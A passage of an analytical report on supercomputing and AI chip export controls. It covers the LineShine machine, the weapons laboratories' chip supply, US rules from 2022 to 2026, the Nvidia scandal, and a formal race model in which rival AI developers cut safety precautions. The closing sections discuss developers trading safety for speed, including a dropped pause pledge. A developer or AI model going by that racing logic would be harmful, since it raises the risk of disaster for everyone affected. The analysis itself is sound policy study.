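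Other parts of a chip shrink less, so the real gain is smaller. Nvidia's H100 does about 67 teraflops in double precision and 990 in 16-bit arithmetic, a ratio of 15. In its successor, the B200, Nvidia raised the 16-bit speed to about 2,250 teraflops and let the double-precision speed fall to about 40.

The two kinds of work also make different demands on memory and networks. In a typical simulation, each processor mainly exchanges data with those handling neighbouring regions of the grid. AI training regularly combines results from all the processors. The National Academies reported that the Los Alamos weapons programs they examined were held back mainly by waiting for data, and rarely by arithmetic speed. When Los Alamos tried Intel processors with faster memory, two of these programs ran about eight times as fast without any change to their code.

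AI chips also have fast memory, which weapons designers' programs need at least as much as double-precision arithmetic. The AI boom paid for this memory, so it has helped them in this respect.

The gap in size between company and public machines has grown so quickly because of who owns them. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year between 2019 and early 2025, compared with 1.9 times for public ones. Over six years, these rates make a company machine nearly 390 times as powerful and a public one 47 times. A company can sell access to its models, use the revenue to attract investors and buy a larger machine. A public laboratory depends on a budget that legislators set, and its simulations do not earn money for the next computer.

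### LineShine

TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced in June that the Chinese machine LineShine had reached 2.198 exaflops on HPL, 80% of its theoretical speed. A team led by Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University designed it, according to the university's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) dates the start of development to 2023.

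LineShine's designers put units for matrix arithmetic into every core of its LX2 processors instead of using separate accelerators. One LX2 can do 60 teraflops in double precision, nearly as much as an H100, and draws about the same power. In 16-bit arithmetic it can do only 241 teraflops, a quarter of what an H100 can, because the LX2's designers gave far more weight to physics than Nvidia did.

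This choice accounts for LineShine's fourth place on HPL-MxP, the benchmark that allows lower precision. LineShine reached 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its HPL speed. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops, Aurora 11.6 and Frontier 11.4, between 8 and 12 times their HPL speeds. LineShine scored lower because it has less low-precision hardware, not because its software is poor. Its score is about 72% of its theoretical 16-bit speed, while El Capitan's is only about 38% of its own.

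LineShine's memory bandwidth is better matched to its computing speed than TaihuLight's was. An LX2 processor can do about 15 double-precision operations for each byte it fetches from its fastest memory, against 22.5 for TaihuLight's processor. LineShine also ranked first on HPCG, the test with more irregular data traffic, where TaihuLight had come third.

Dongarra listed 14 entries for the Gordon Bell awards that used LineShine, six of which became finalists. One group combined AI with chemical simulation to screen ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. Another replaced parts of a global climate model with AI and cut the computation it needed by 62%. These programs apply fairly specialised AI to scientific problems, and none competes with commercial chatbots. The machine has also simulated the airflow over a complete aircraft with about ten billion grid cells. Such simulations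 plainly have both civilian and military uses, though Dongarra did not describe any military work.

He also noted that nobody had said who made the processors or how. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* called the Chinese manufacturer SMIC the obvious candidate, but only because American restrictions rule out the alternatives. The processor is a Chinese design and was probably made in China, though its place of manufacture hasn't been confirmed.

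Experts interviewed by Reuters doubted that LineShine put China ahead in AI, and thought the result might instead reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, The Standard, 2026). Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, was surprised that China had submitted the machine and wanted the recognition, but not that it had the fastest one listed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California argued that if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five".

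Goodrich's claim is plausible even on HPL, the test that suits LineShine best. Microsoft's Eagle reached 561 petaflops with about 14,400 H100s, or 39 teraflops per chip. At that rate, about 56,000 H100s would match LineShine, and Colossus had more than three times as many comparable chips in March 2025. A machine of that size might run HPL less efficiently than Eagle, and newer AI chips are weaker in double precision, but the threefold margin leaves a lot of room for error.

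The experts were probably right about AI, but LineShine's weakness in AI is less reassuring about weapons, because warhead and missile simulations usually need double precision, where the machine is strongest. China has not said that it uses LineShine for these simulations, and earlier Chinese machines already exceeded most estimates of the speed they require.

### One training run on different machines

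A simple calculation shows how far LineShine is from the largest AI sites. Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest that outside researchers had estimated by 2025. If LineShine could train at its full HPL-MxP rate, it would need:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (7.92 × 10^18 per second) ≈ 63 million seconds ≈ 2 years

A site with a million H100-equivalents running at 40% of its theoretical speed would need:

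5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 1,000,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 per second) ≈ 1.3 million seconds ≈ 15 days

Sites of this size exist. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene together have just over 2.1 million H100-equivalents.

The comparison favours LineShine, because HPL-MxP keeps the arithmetic units busier than training does. A training program also has to read data, save its progress and average changes among processors. Using the same 40% for every machine is fairer.

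| Machine | Theoretical 16-bit speed | Time for 5 × 10^26 operations at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 11 exaflops | 3.6 years |
| El Capitan | 44 exaflops | 11 months |
| Colossus, March 2025 | 198 exaflops | 73 days |
| Site with a million H100-equivalents | 990 exaflops | 15 days |

These times assume that each machine does nothing else, never fails and can spread the model efficiently over all its chips. Some training now uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which could roughly halve the times for every machine in the table except LineShine. Dongarra listed no such format for LineShine's processors. The ratio between the first and last rows, about 90, matters more than the exact times.

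A government with the right data and engineers could still use a public supercomputer to train a model comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations by a common estimate, and LineShine could do that many in about 53 days. The government would have to turn away the machine's scientific users during that time, and the resulting model would be well behind the best commercial ones.

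### The TOP500 lists of 2026

The ten leading machines were unchanged in the list TOP500 (2026) published on 16 November. Only 27 systems were new, compared with 45 a year earlier, when The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* had already found that year's list weak. The largest new system, South Korea's Hangang, ranked 12th with 343 petaflops.

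The combined HPL speed of all 500 machines on the TOP500 list rose by 4.4% in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). At that pace it would grow by about 9% a year. By contrast, the amount of AI computing power the industry added each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

ITPro blamed the AI boom, which had made memory and other components hard to get. This is probably part of the explanation, but neither ITPro nor Tom's Hardware identified a supercomputer that was cancelled or delayed for lack of parts. Turnover was also falling before the boom. TOP500 (2020) reported that the November 2020 list had the fewest new systems of any list up to that time. Laboratories replace their largest machines only every five or six years, so a list with few new systems can also mean that several laboratories have recently finished replacing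 theirs and the next machines are not ready.

China's count fell from 30 systems in June, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), to the 18 that Qazinform reported for November. At least one of those 18 was new, a China Telecom cloud system that ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) singled out for combining Chinese processors with Chinese accelerators. If both counts are right, at least 13 of the 27 machines that dropped off the list were Chinese. LineShine's entry in June therefore did not mean that China had resumed submitting its machines as it did before.

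### AI demand and the weapons laboratories

The laboratories that helped create the supercomputer industry now have to buy from an industry that serves other customers. By Nvidia's count, its technology was in 81% of the systems on the June 2026 list and 90% of those new to it.

The National Academies anticipated this problem in 2023, when they found that the NNSA could no longer steer the development of advanced computing as it once had. IBM had largely left the top of the market, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had bought Cray, was the only American company still assembling the largest machines. The cloud companies were designing their own chips but not selling them. One leading cloud company was worth more than all the traditional computer makers combined.

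The Academies concluded that the NNSA's habit of specifying and buying a leading machine every five or six years was unlikely to keep working. They thought it possible that no company would accept the financial risk of building a suitable one. They recommended working with chip designers earlier and more closely, and partnering with cloud companies.

In May 2026 managers at Sandia described similar worries to a reporter. Sandia uses its computers to simulate how hypersonic nuclear weapons would fly through the atmosphere and what would happen if one warhead exploded near another, and the managers were increasingly unsure where they would find chips for such high-precision work. Steve Monk, who runs the laboratory's supercomputing team, said the outlook was "a bit stressful in terms of our ability to deliver to the mission". He was talking about future purchases, and the article gave no example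 of a weapons calculation that Sandia had been unable to run.

Sandia has been testing chips from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up, as an alternative. NextSilicon's design adjusts itself to each program and spends less energy moving data to and from memory. The chips passed a set of general tests in May, and Sandia was due to decide in the autumn whether to try them on problems that resemble nuclear weapons work. AMD was also preparing a version of its chips for scientific computing.

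Nvidia disputed that it was abandoning science. Daniel Ernst, who directs its supercomputing products, said the company aimed for a balanced chip that could run real scientific programs alongside AI. Ian Cutress, a chip analyst, said the double-precision performance of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, had declined by some measures. Both can be right, because a program that mostly waits for data may run faster on a chip with better memory and slower arithmetic.

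Nvidia also promotes the emulation of double precision, which works much like multiplying large numbers by hand in pieces. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 with a device that handles only two digits at a time, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78:

(12 × 56) × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + (34 × 78) = 7,006,652

Four small multiplications replace one large one and give the exact answer. A double-precision number, with 53 binary digits, must be split into about eight pieces of seven digits each. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of the other would take 64 operations, but skipping the products too small to affect the result leaves about 36.

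Emulation therefore saves time if a chip does low-precision arithmetic more than 36 times as fast as double precision. The B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it could emulate double precision at about 125 teraflops (4,500 ÷ 36), three times its normal double-precision speed. Splitting and recombining the numbers reduces this gain somewhat, and numbers that vary very widely in size may need to be split into more pieces.

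The method works well for multiplying large matrices, which is what HPL mostly does. It helps much less with the Los Alamos programs that spend their time fetching data, although weak double precision also slows those programs less. A shortage of fast memory may be a bigger problem for the laboratories than the loss of double-precision circuits.

The laboratories' orders are small enough that a determined government could probably get them filled. Nvidia shipped two million H100s in 2024, by a conservative estimate, and El Capitan's roughly 46,000 accelerators equal about 2% of that number. The National Academies recorded that the Energy Department invoked national security priorities to obtain parts for its exascale machines during the chip shortage of the early 2020s. Such powers can give a laboratory priority over other buyers, but they cannot make a company design a chip that only a few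 laboratories want.

So far the laboratories have found suppliers. In October 2025 Los Alamos chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia to build Mission, its next machine for nuclear weapons work. Mission is to use the same Rubin chips that worry other scientists.

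## From supercomputer controls to AI chip controls, 2022 to 2026

By the end of 2021 the US government had put at least 16 Chinese organisations linked to supercomputing on the Entity List, starting with the four responsible for Tianhe-2. But companies can change their names faster than officials can list them. In 2019, the year the supercomputer manufacturer Sugon joined the list, some of its former executives founded a server company, Nettrix, which the United States did not list until 2025. The Wire China, a business magazine, also found that the website of a newer firm, Changkuai, uses a registration number belonging to Hygon, a listed chip company, and that Changkuai's patents carry the same three names as some of Sugon's.

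On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting a whole class of chips, whichever Chinese customer wanted them.

### The rule of October 2022

In late August, the department had already sent Nvidia and AMD notices limiting their exports, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The October rule made such limits public and general. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips, so that China could not simply replace the imports.

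Part of the rule still concerned supercomputers, which it defined as systems with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. That volume would hold 400 racks, each four feet wide, four feet deep and six and a half feet high, covering 6,400 square feet of floor. The volume limit was meant to distinguish a supercomputer from ordinary servers spread across a large data centre. Tianhe-2A, with a peak of 94.97 petaflops, would have fallen just short of the 100-petaflop threshold, and TaihuLight, with 125, would have passed it.

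Exporters needed a licence if they knew that a chip or computer on the control list was going into such a machine in China, even if the item was otherwise freely available. Like the American rules of 1995, this requirement depended on what the seller knew about the buyer.

The chip limits did not depend on the buyer's plans. A chip needed a licence for China if it met both of these conditions:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.
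- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 4,992. Its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials would normally refuse a licence. They also applied the limits to chips made abroad with American technology, including those from the Taiwanese factories that made most of the world's advanced chips.

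### Where weapons simulation ends and AI begins

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the military reasons for the controls. It puts AI first, stating that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", and for autonomous systems that jam radar or intercept signals. It also makes the traditional argument about simulation, that China was using the same technology to "improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It objects to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens as well.

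The rule's background section does not separate the two kinds of work, but the arithmetic of the chip limit does. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, does about 67 trillion double-precision operations per second and 989 trillion 16-bit ones:

67 × 64 bits = 4,288

989 × 16 bits ≈ 15,800

The limit of 4,800 applies to a chip's higher score. The H100 exceeded it only because of its AI arithmetic, and would have stayed under it in double precision, which weapons simulation usually needs. LineShine's processor would score about 3,900 at either precision, also under the limit. So although officials cited nuclear weapons as a reason for the rule, the chip limit mainly caught AI hardware. Only the supercomputer definition fitted weapons simulation.

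A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) combined the two arguments. It described AI models as tools that could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and by that reasoning a chip could be dangerous even if nobody used it to simulate a warhead.

There was little evidence of military use in either year. In 2022 officials cited their own earlier listings and an intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The forecast is a reason to worry about Chinese warheads, but China could build many more of them to existing designs without AI chips.

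### The performance score of 2023

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by making chips for China with the same computing power as the restricted ones but slower links between chips. The A800 and H800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, so they met only one of the rule's two conditions for export controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model that established its reputation abroad, on 2,048 H800s.

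In October 2023 the bureau stopped using link speed as a test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. It kept the arithmetic score, now called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, as it does in most manufacturers' figures. If a chip works at several precisions, the highest score counts. Many AI chips score about the same at different precisions, because halving the number of bits doubles the speed. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368.

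The bureau also added a second measure to stop buyers from getting round the limit with "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips":

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. If Nvidia had cut the design into four equal chips, each would have scored about 3,950, below 4,800. But each would also have had a quarter of the area, so its density would still have been about 19.4.

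| Treatment of data-centre chips in 2023 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence needed | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Exporter must first notify the government | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Exporter must first notify the government | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) places chips in the lower two rows in a "grey zone", where officials could let a sale proceed or demand a licence. The H20 fell outside all four rows because its score was just under 2,400 and its density, about 2.9, was just under 3.2.

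The bureau also extended the chip controls to more than 40 countries and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China. It aimed to stop Chinese firms from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries or middlemen.

The H20 exposed a weakness in the score, which leaves out memory. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read most of the model from memory. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, needs about 21 milliseconds to read the model once. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and needs about 17.5 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 could therefore produce text slightly faster than the H100, although it does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second. The H100 would be far better for training or for serving many users at once. In December 2024 the Bureau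 of Industry and Security added controls on the fast memory that AI chips use, but the H20 remained on sale in China.

### A worldwide rule and two reversals

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 exempt allies and partners, while many other countries would have had a national cap. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer each year, would have needed no licence. The rule would also have extended controls from computing hardware to the files that contain the most advanced private AI models.

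The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and never enforced it. It also halted H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The official reason for the halt was national security, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal by arguing that China should get enough American technology to become dependent on it, though not the best products.

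This argument is hard to apply to the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, because its score is more than six times the H20's. But the administration cleared H200 sales in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, and in January 2026 it changed the licensing policy from likely refusal to case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

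| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillions of operations per second | TPP | Memory speed, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,800 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The new TPP limit is just above the TPP of the MI325X, which officials gave as an example of a chip they might approve. They seem to have chosen the products first and the limit afterwards, a practice Congress's auditors had criticised when export controls used MTOPS. Sellers also had to promise that American customers would not wait longer for chips, have an American laboratory test each shipment, and sell China no more than half as many units of a product as they shipped to American customers.

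A limit of half the number shipped within the United States is generous. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s there, it could have sold 500,000 to China. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about a month.

Few chips went to China under the new policy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. The Wire China reported that Beijing had blocked Chinese companies from importing the chips.

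### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on them in foreign data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released an interim final rule to limit this, scheduled to take effect three days later. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms restrictions, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

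The duty also applies to data centres that already have the chips. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already renting more than that had 90 days to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

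The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) identifies the threat as advanced AI, which the Trump administration now calls "Super Intelligence". It says that a country could use AI models to develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons", and for cyber-espionage, sabotage of computer systems and disinformation. The fear had broadened from a computer that might simulate a nuclear explosion, as in 2015, to a model that might help with almost any military task.

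The limit is low for that purpose. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, and the formula agrees:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, that many H100s would take about 12 days to train GPT-3 and two years to train GPT-4. DeepSeek used nearly three times as many comparable chips to train V3. A Chinese firm therefore could not rent enough chips under the limit to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

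It might still rent 700 chips in each of several data centres. The bureau anticipated this by adding up the chips in "linked data centers" that share their work. Training one model usually requires such links, but answering users' questions does not, because each question can go to a different site. The rule therefore probably restricts training Chinese models more than using them.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that the bureau has the power to impose every part of the rule. The bureau maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited some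 of these rentals, which surprised lawyers who had read that rule differently.

### The resignation at Nvidia

Four days before the bureau released the rule, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) and CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) both connect his departure to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with priority access to Nvidia's chips. *University of Arizona grad takes helm of Nvidia* cites media reports that the US government had investigated whether Megaspeed helped China obtain restricted chips.

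The spying allegation is unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on the day of the resignation that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, and Beijing has denied the claim. A few days earlier, Nvidia's board had said it had no reason to think company secrets or national security had been harmed, according to TheWrap's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Affair Scandal*, but the board's outside review had barely begun.

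*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The timing fits, but the bureau had already sought authority over rented computing, and Nvidia had warned in July that such limits could materially affect its business. The bureau's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale took as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The scandal may have settled that disagreement, since Huang had been the best-connected opponent of tighter limits.

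On 1 December Huang answered questions from members of Congress under oath. He accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, whose account appears in the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Huang denied that the company had broken the law or supplied restricted chips to anyone it thought would pass them on, and said he had not thought the woman was a spy.

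Lawmakers from both parties have since pushed several bills. One would let Congress block licences for chip sales to China, and another would make chipmakers track where their processors are. Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### What Chinese military buyers wanted

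Procurement records show military demand more directly than the government's rules do. In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with a database of government purchases. It found that at least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations with military links. The buyers included five of the seven universities known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", subsidiaries of three of China's largest defence contractors, and a unit of the Chinese army.

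The records show that Nvidia's commercial partners also serve military customers, but not how many Nvidia chips those customers received, because they list winning bids rather than deliveries. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or equivalents, but the records do not establish that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia said that companies can join its partner network without receiving anything from it.

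The count could be too high or too low. It includes buyers whose names officials had removed from the records, and these are usually, but not always, sensitive bodies. It leaves out partners missing from the database and universities that do defence work but are not on the Entity List. The magazine also used Nvidia's partner list from 2026, so some companies may have won their bids before they became partners.

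The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan, or $250,000, enough at typical prices for roughly one server with eight H100s. Such a server could run a fairly large language model, analyse satellite images or train a small model for a drone, but it could not train a model like GPT-4. The records therefore suggest that military researchers want modest amounts of computing for many projects. Limits on large data centres do least to stop this kind of demand.

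Nvidia's spokesperson said that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". Nvidia had an interest in playing down its role, but the claim is plausible for small projects. If it is right, American chips are more a convenience than a necessity for the Chinese armed forces. The tenders that specified Nvidia products suggest that some buyers still preferred them.

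### Do the chip controls work?

Supporters of the controls say that China is short of AI chips. The boom in rented computing supports this, because Chinese firms would have had less reason to rent chips abroad if they could have bought the same ones at home. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was bans on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. He had no evident reason to flatter American officials, but he may have exaggerated the obstacle to make his results more impressive.

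By August 2026 Nvidia was earning almost nothing from Chinese data centres, so direct legal sales had nearly stopped. This is weaker evidence of a chip shortage in China than it appears, because in 2026 Beijing was refusing chips that Washington was willing to license. A government facing a desperate shortage would be unlikely to do that. Beijing may have judged that protecting Chinese chipmakers was worth some delay in AI.

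Critics say that the controls have sped up Chinese chipmakers' progress. Huang made this argument in May 2025, when he called the policy a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years (SHINE, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*). He was trying to sell chips there, but the mechanism he described makes sense, because a ban on the leading product gives its local competitors customers, money and practice.

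Market share alone cannot show whether the controls have left China with more or less computing power. Suppose that China bought 100 chips a year before the controls, 95 of them from Nvidia, and now buys 120, half of them from Nvidia. Chinese makers' sales have risen from 5 chips to 60, but if China would have bought 200 chips without the controls, it is still 80 short. Both sides could cite these numbers to support their case. Settling the argument would require reliable figures for Chinese chip production and an estimate of how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

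China was also replacing foreign processors long before 2022, as NUDT did after the 2015 ban, so the controls cannot be the only cause of its progress. LineShine is evidence that Chinese engineers can design a fast processor, but not that Chinese factories can make competitive AI chips by the million. That depends partly on manufacturing equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, and CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) argued that American controls could not work without those countries. Both later restricted some of these sales. If the controls have a lasting effect, as supporters claim, it probably comes from the limits on equipment, because a company can rent or smuggle a finished chip more easily than it can build a chip factory.

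Smuggling certainly happens, but nobody knows how much. Prosecutions give only a minimum, because they reveal only the schemes that failed. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, linked to a report of an arrest over an alleged $300 million scheme to smuggle GPU servers. At $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy at most 10,000 H100s, a twentieth as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) repeats a report, which no official has confirmed, that a former Megaspeed executive's ties to Jensen Huang had helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach China.

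The controls have probably made large training runs in China slower and more expensive, since a company that wants 100,000 of the best chips in one place cannot easily hide them. The controls are much less likely to keep advanced computing out of weapons laboratories. China's hypersonics centre acquired a petaflop computer in 2016. Fifteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, would match its theoretical speed.

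## Whether competition over computing power speeds an AI race and raises the danger of conflict

The American chip controls are based on the assumption that more computing power leads to more capable AI and, through it, greater military strength. If that is correct, competition over hardware could speed up the AI race and make war more likely.

### Three ways hardware could speed up AI

More hardware most obviously allows larger training runs. GPT-4 took about 65 times as many operations to train as GPT-3 had three years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text falls steadily as training compute grows:

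error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute cuts a model's error by about 11%, and using a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Each improvement therefore takes far more compute than the last, which helps explain why AI companies want so many chips. The two largest American AI sites together now have about ten times as much computing power as Colossus had in March 2025. But hardware doesn't account for all the progress in AI, since DeepSeek trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips.

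Spare hardware also lets people use a new method immediately, without building anything first. If someone found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the operations, a run that would have taken LineShine 3.6 years would take just over four months, and a site with a million H100-equivalents would finish in a day and a half instead of 15 days.

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, is a small example. Los Alamos ordered it before there were reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and by August 2025 the weapons laboratories were running such models on Venado, which had moved to a classified network (NNSA, 2025). But running a model takes much less computing than training one. Most companies also keep their chips busy, so in practice a new method has to displace other work.

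Rivalry can also become a reason to be less careful. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

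In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, which is stronger evidence of what developers do than speeches are. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so this kind of competitive pressure would exist even without China.

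### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

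A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is. Suppose both start at a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting its level by 0.01:

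- Its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005.

Cutting safety raises the team's expected payoff, so the team does it, and the other team has the same reason to follow. Both stop at a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

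In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

s = µ / (e × n)

The model's other formulas cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Together they give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
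| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ. More teams usually make it more dangerous. The surprising result is that the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everyone knows, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows:

leader's safety = lead over the second team / e

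With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

### Do states fit the model?

Under the last formula, chip controls could raise or lower the leader's safety. Suppose the United States leads China by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.6. If controls widen the lead to 0.4 and leave enmity unchanged, safety rises to 0.8. If they also raise enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.4.

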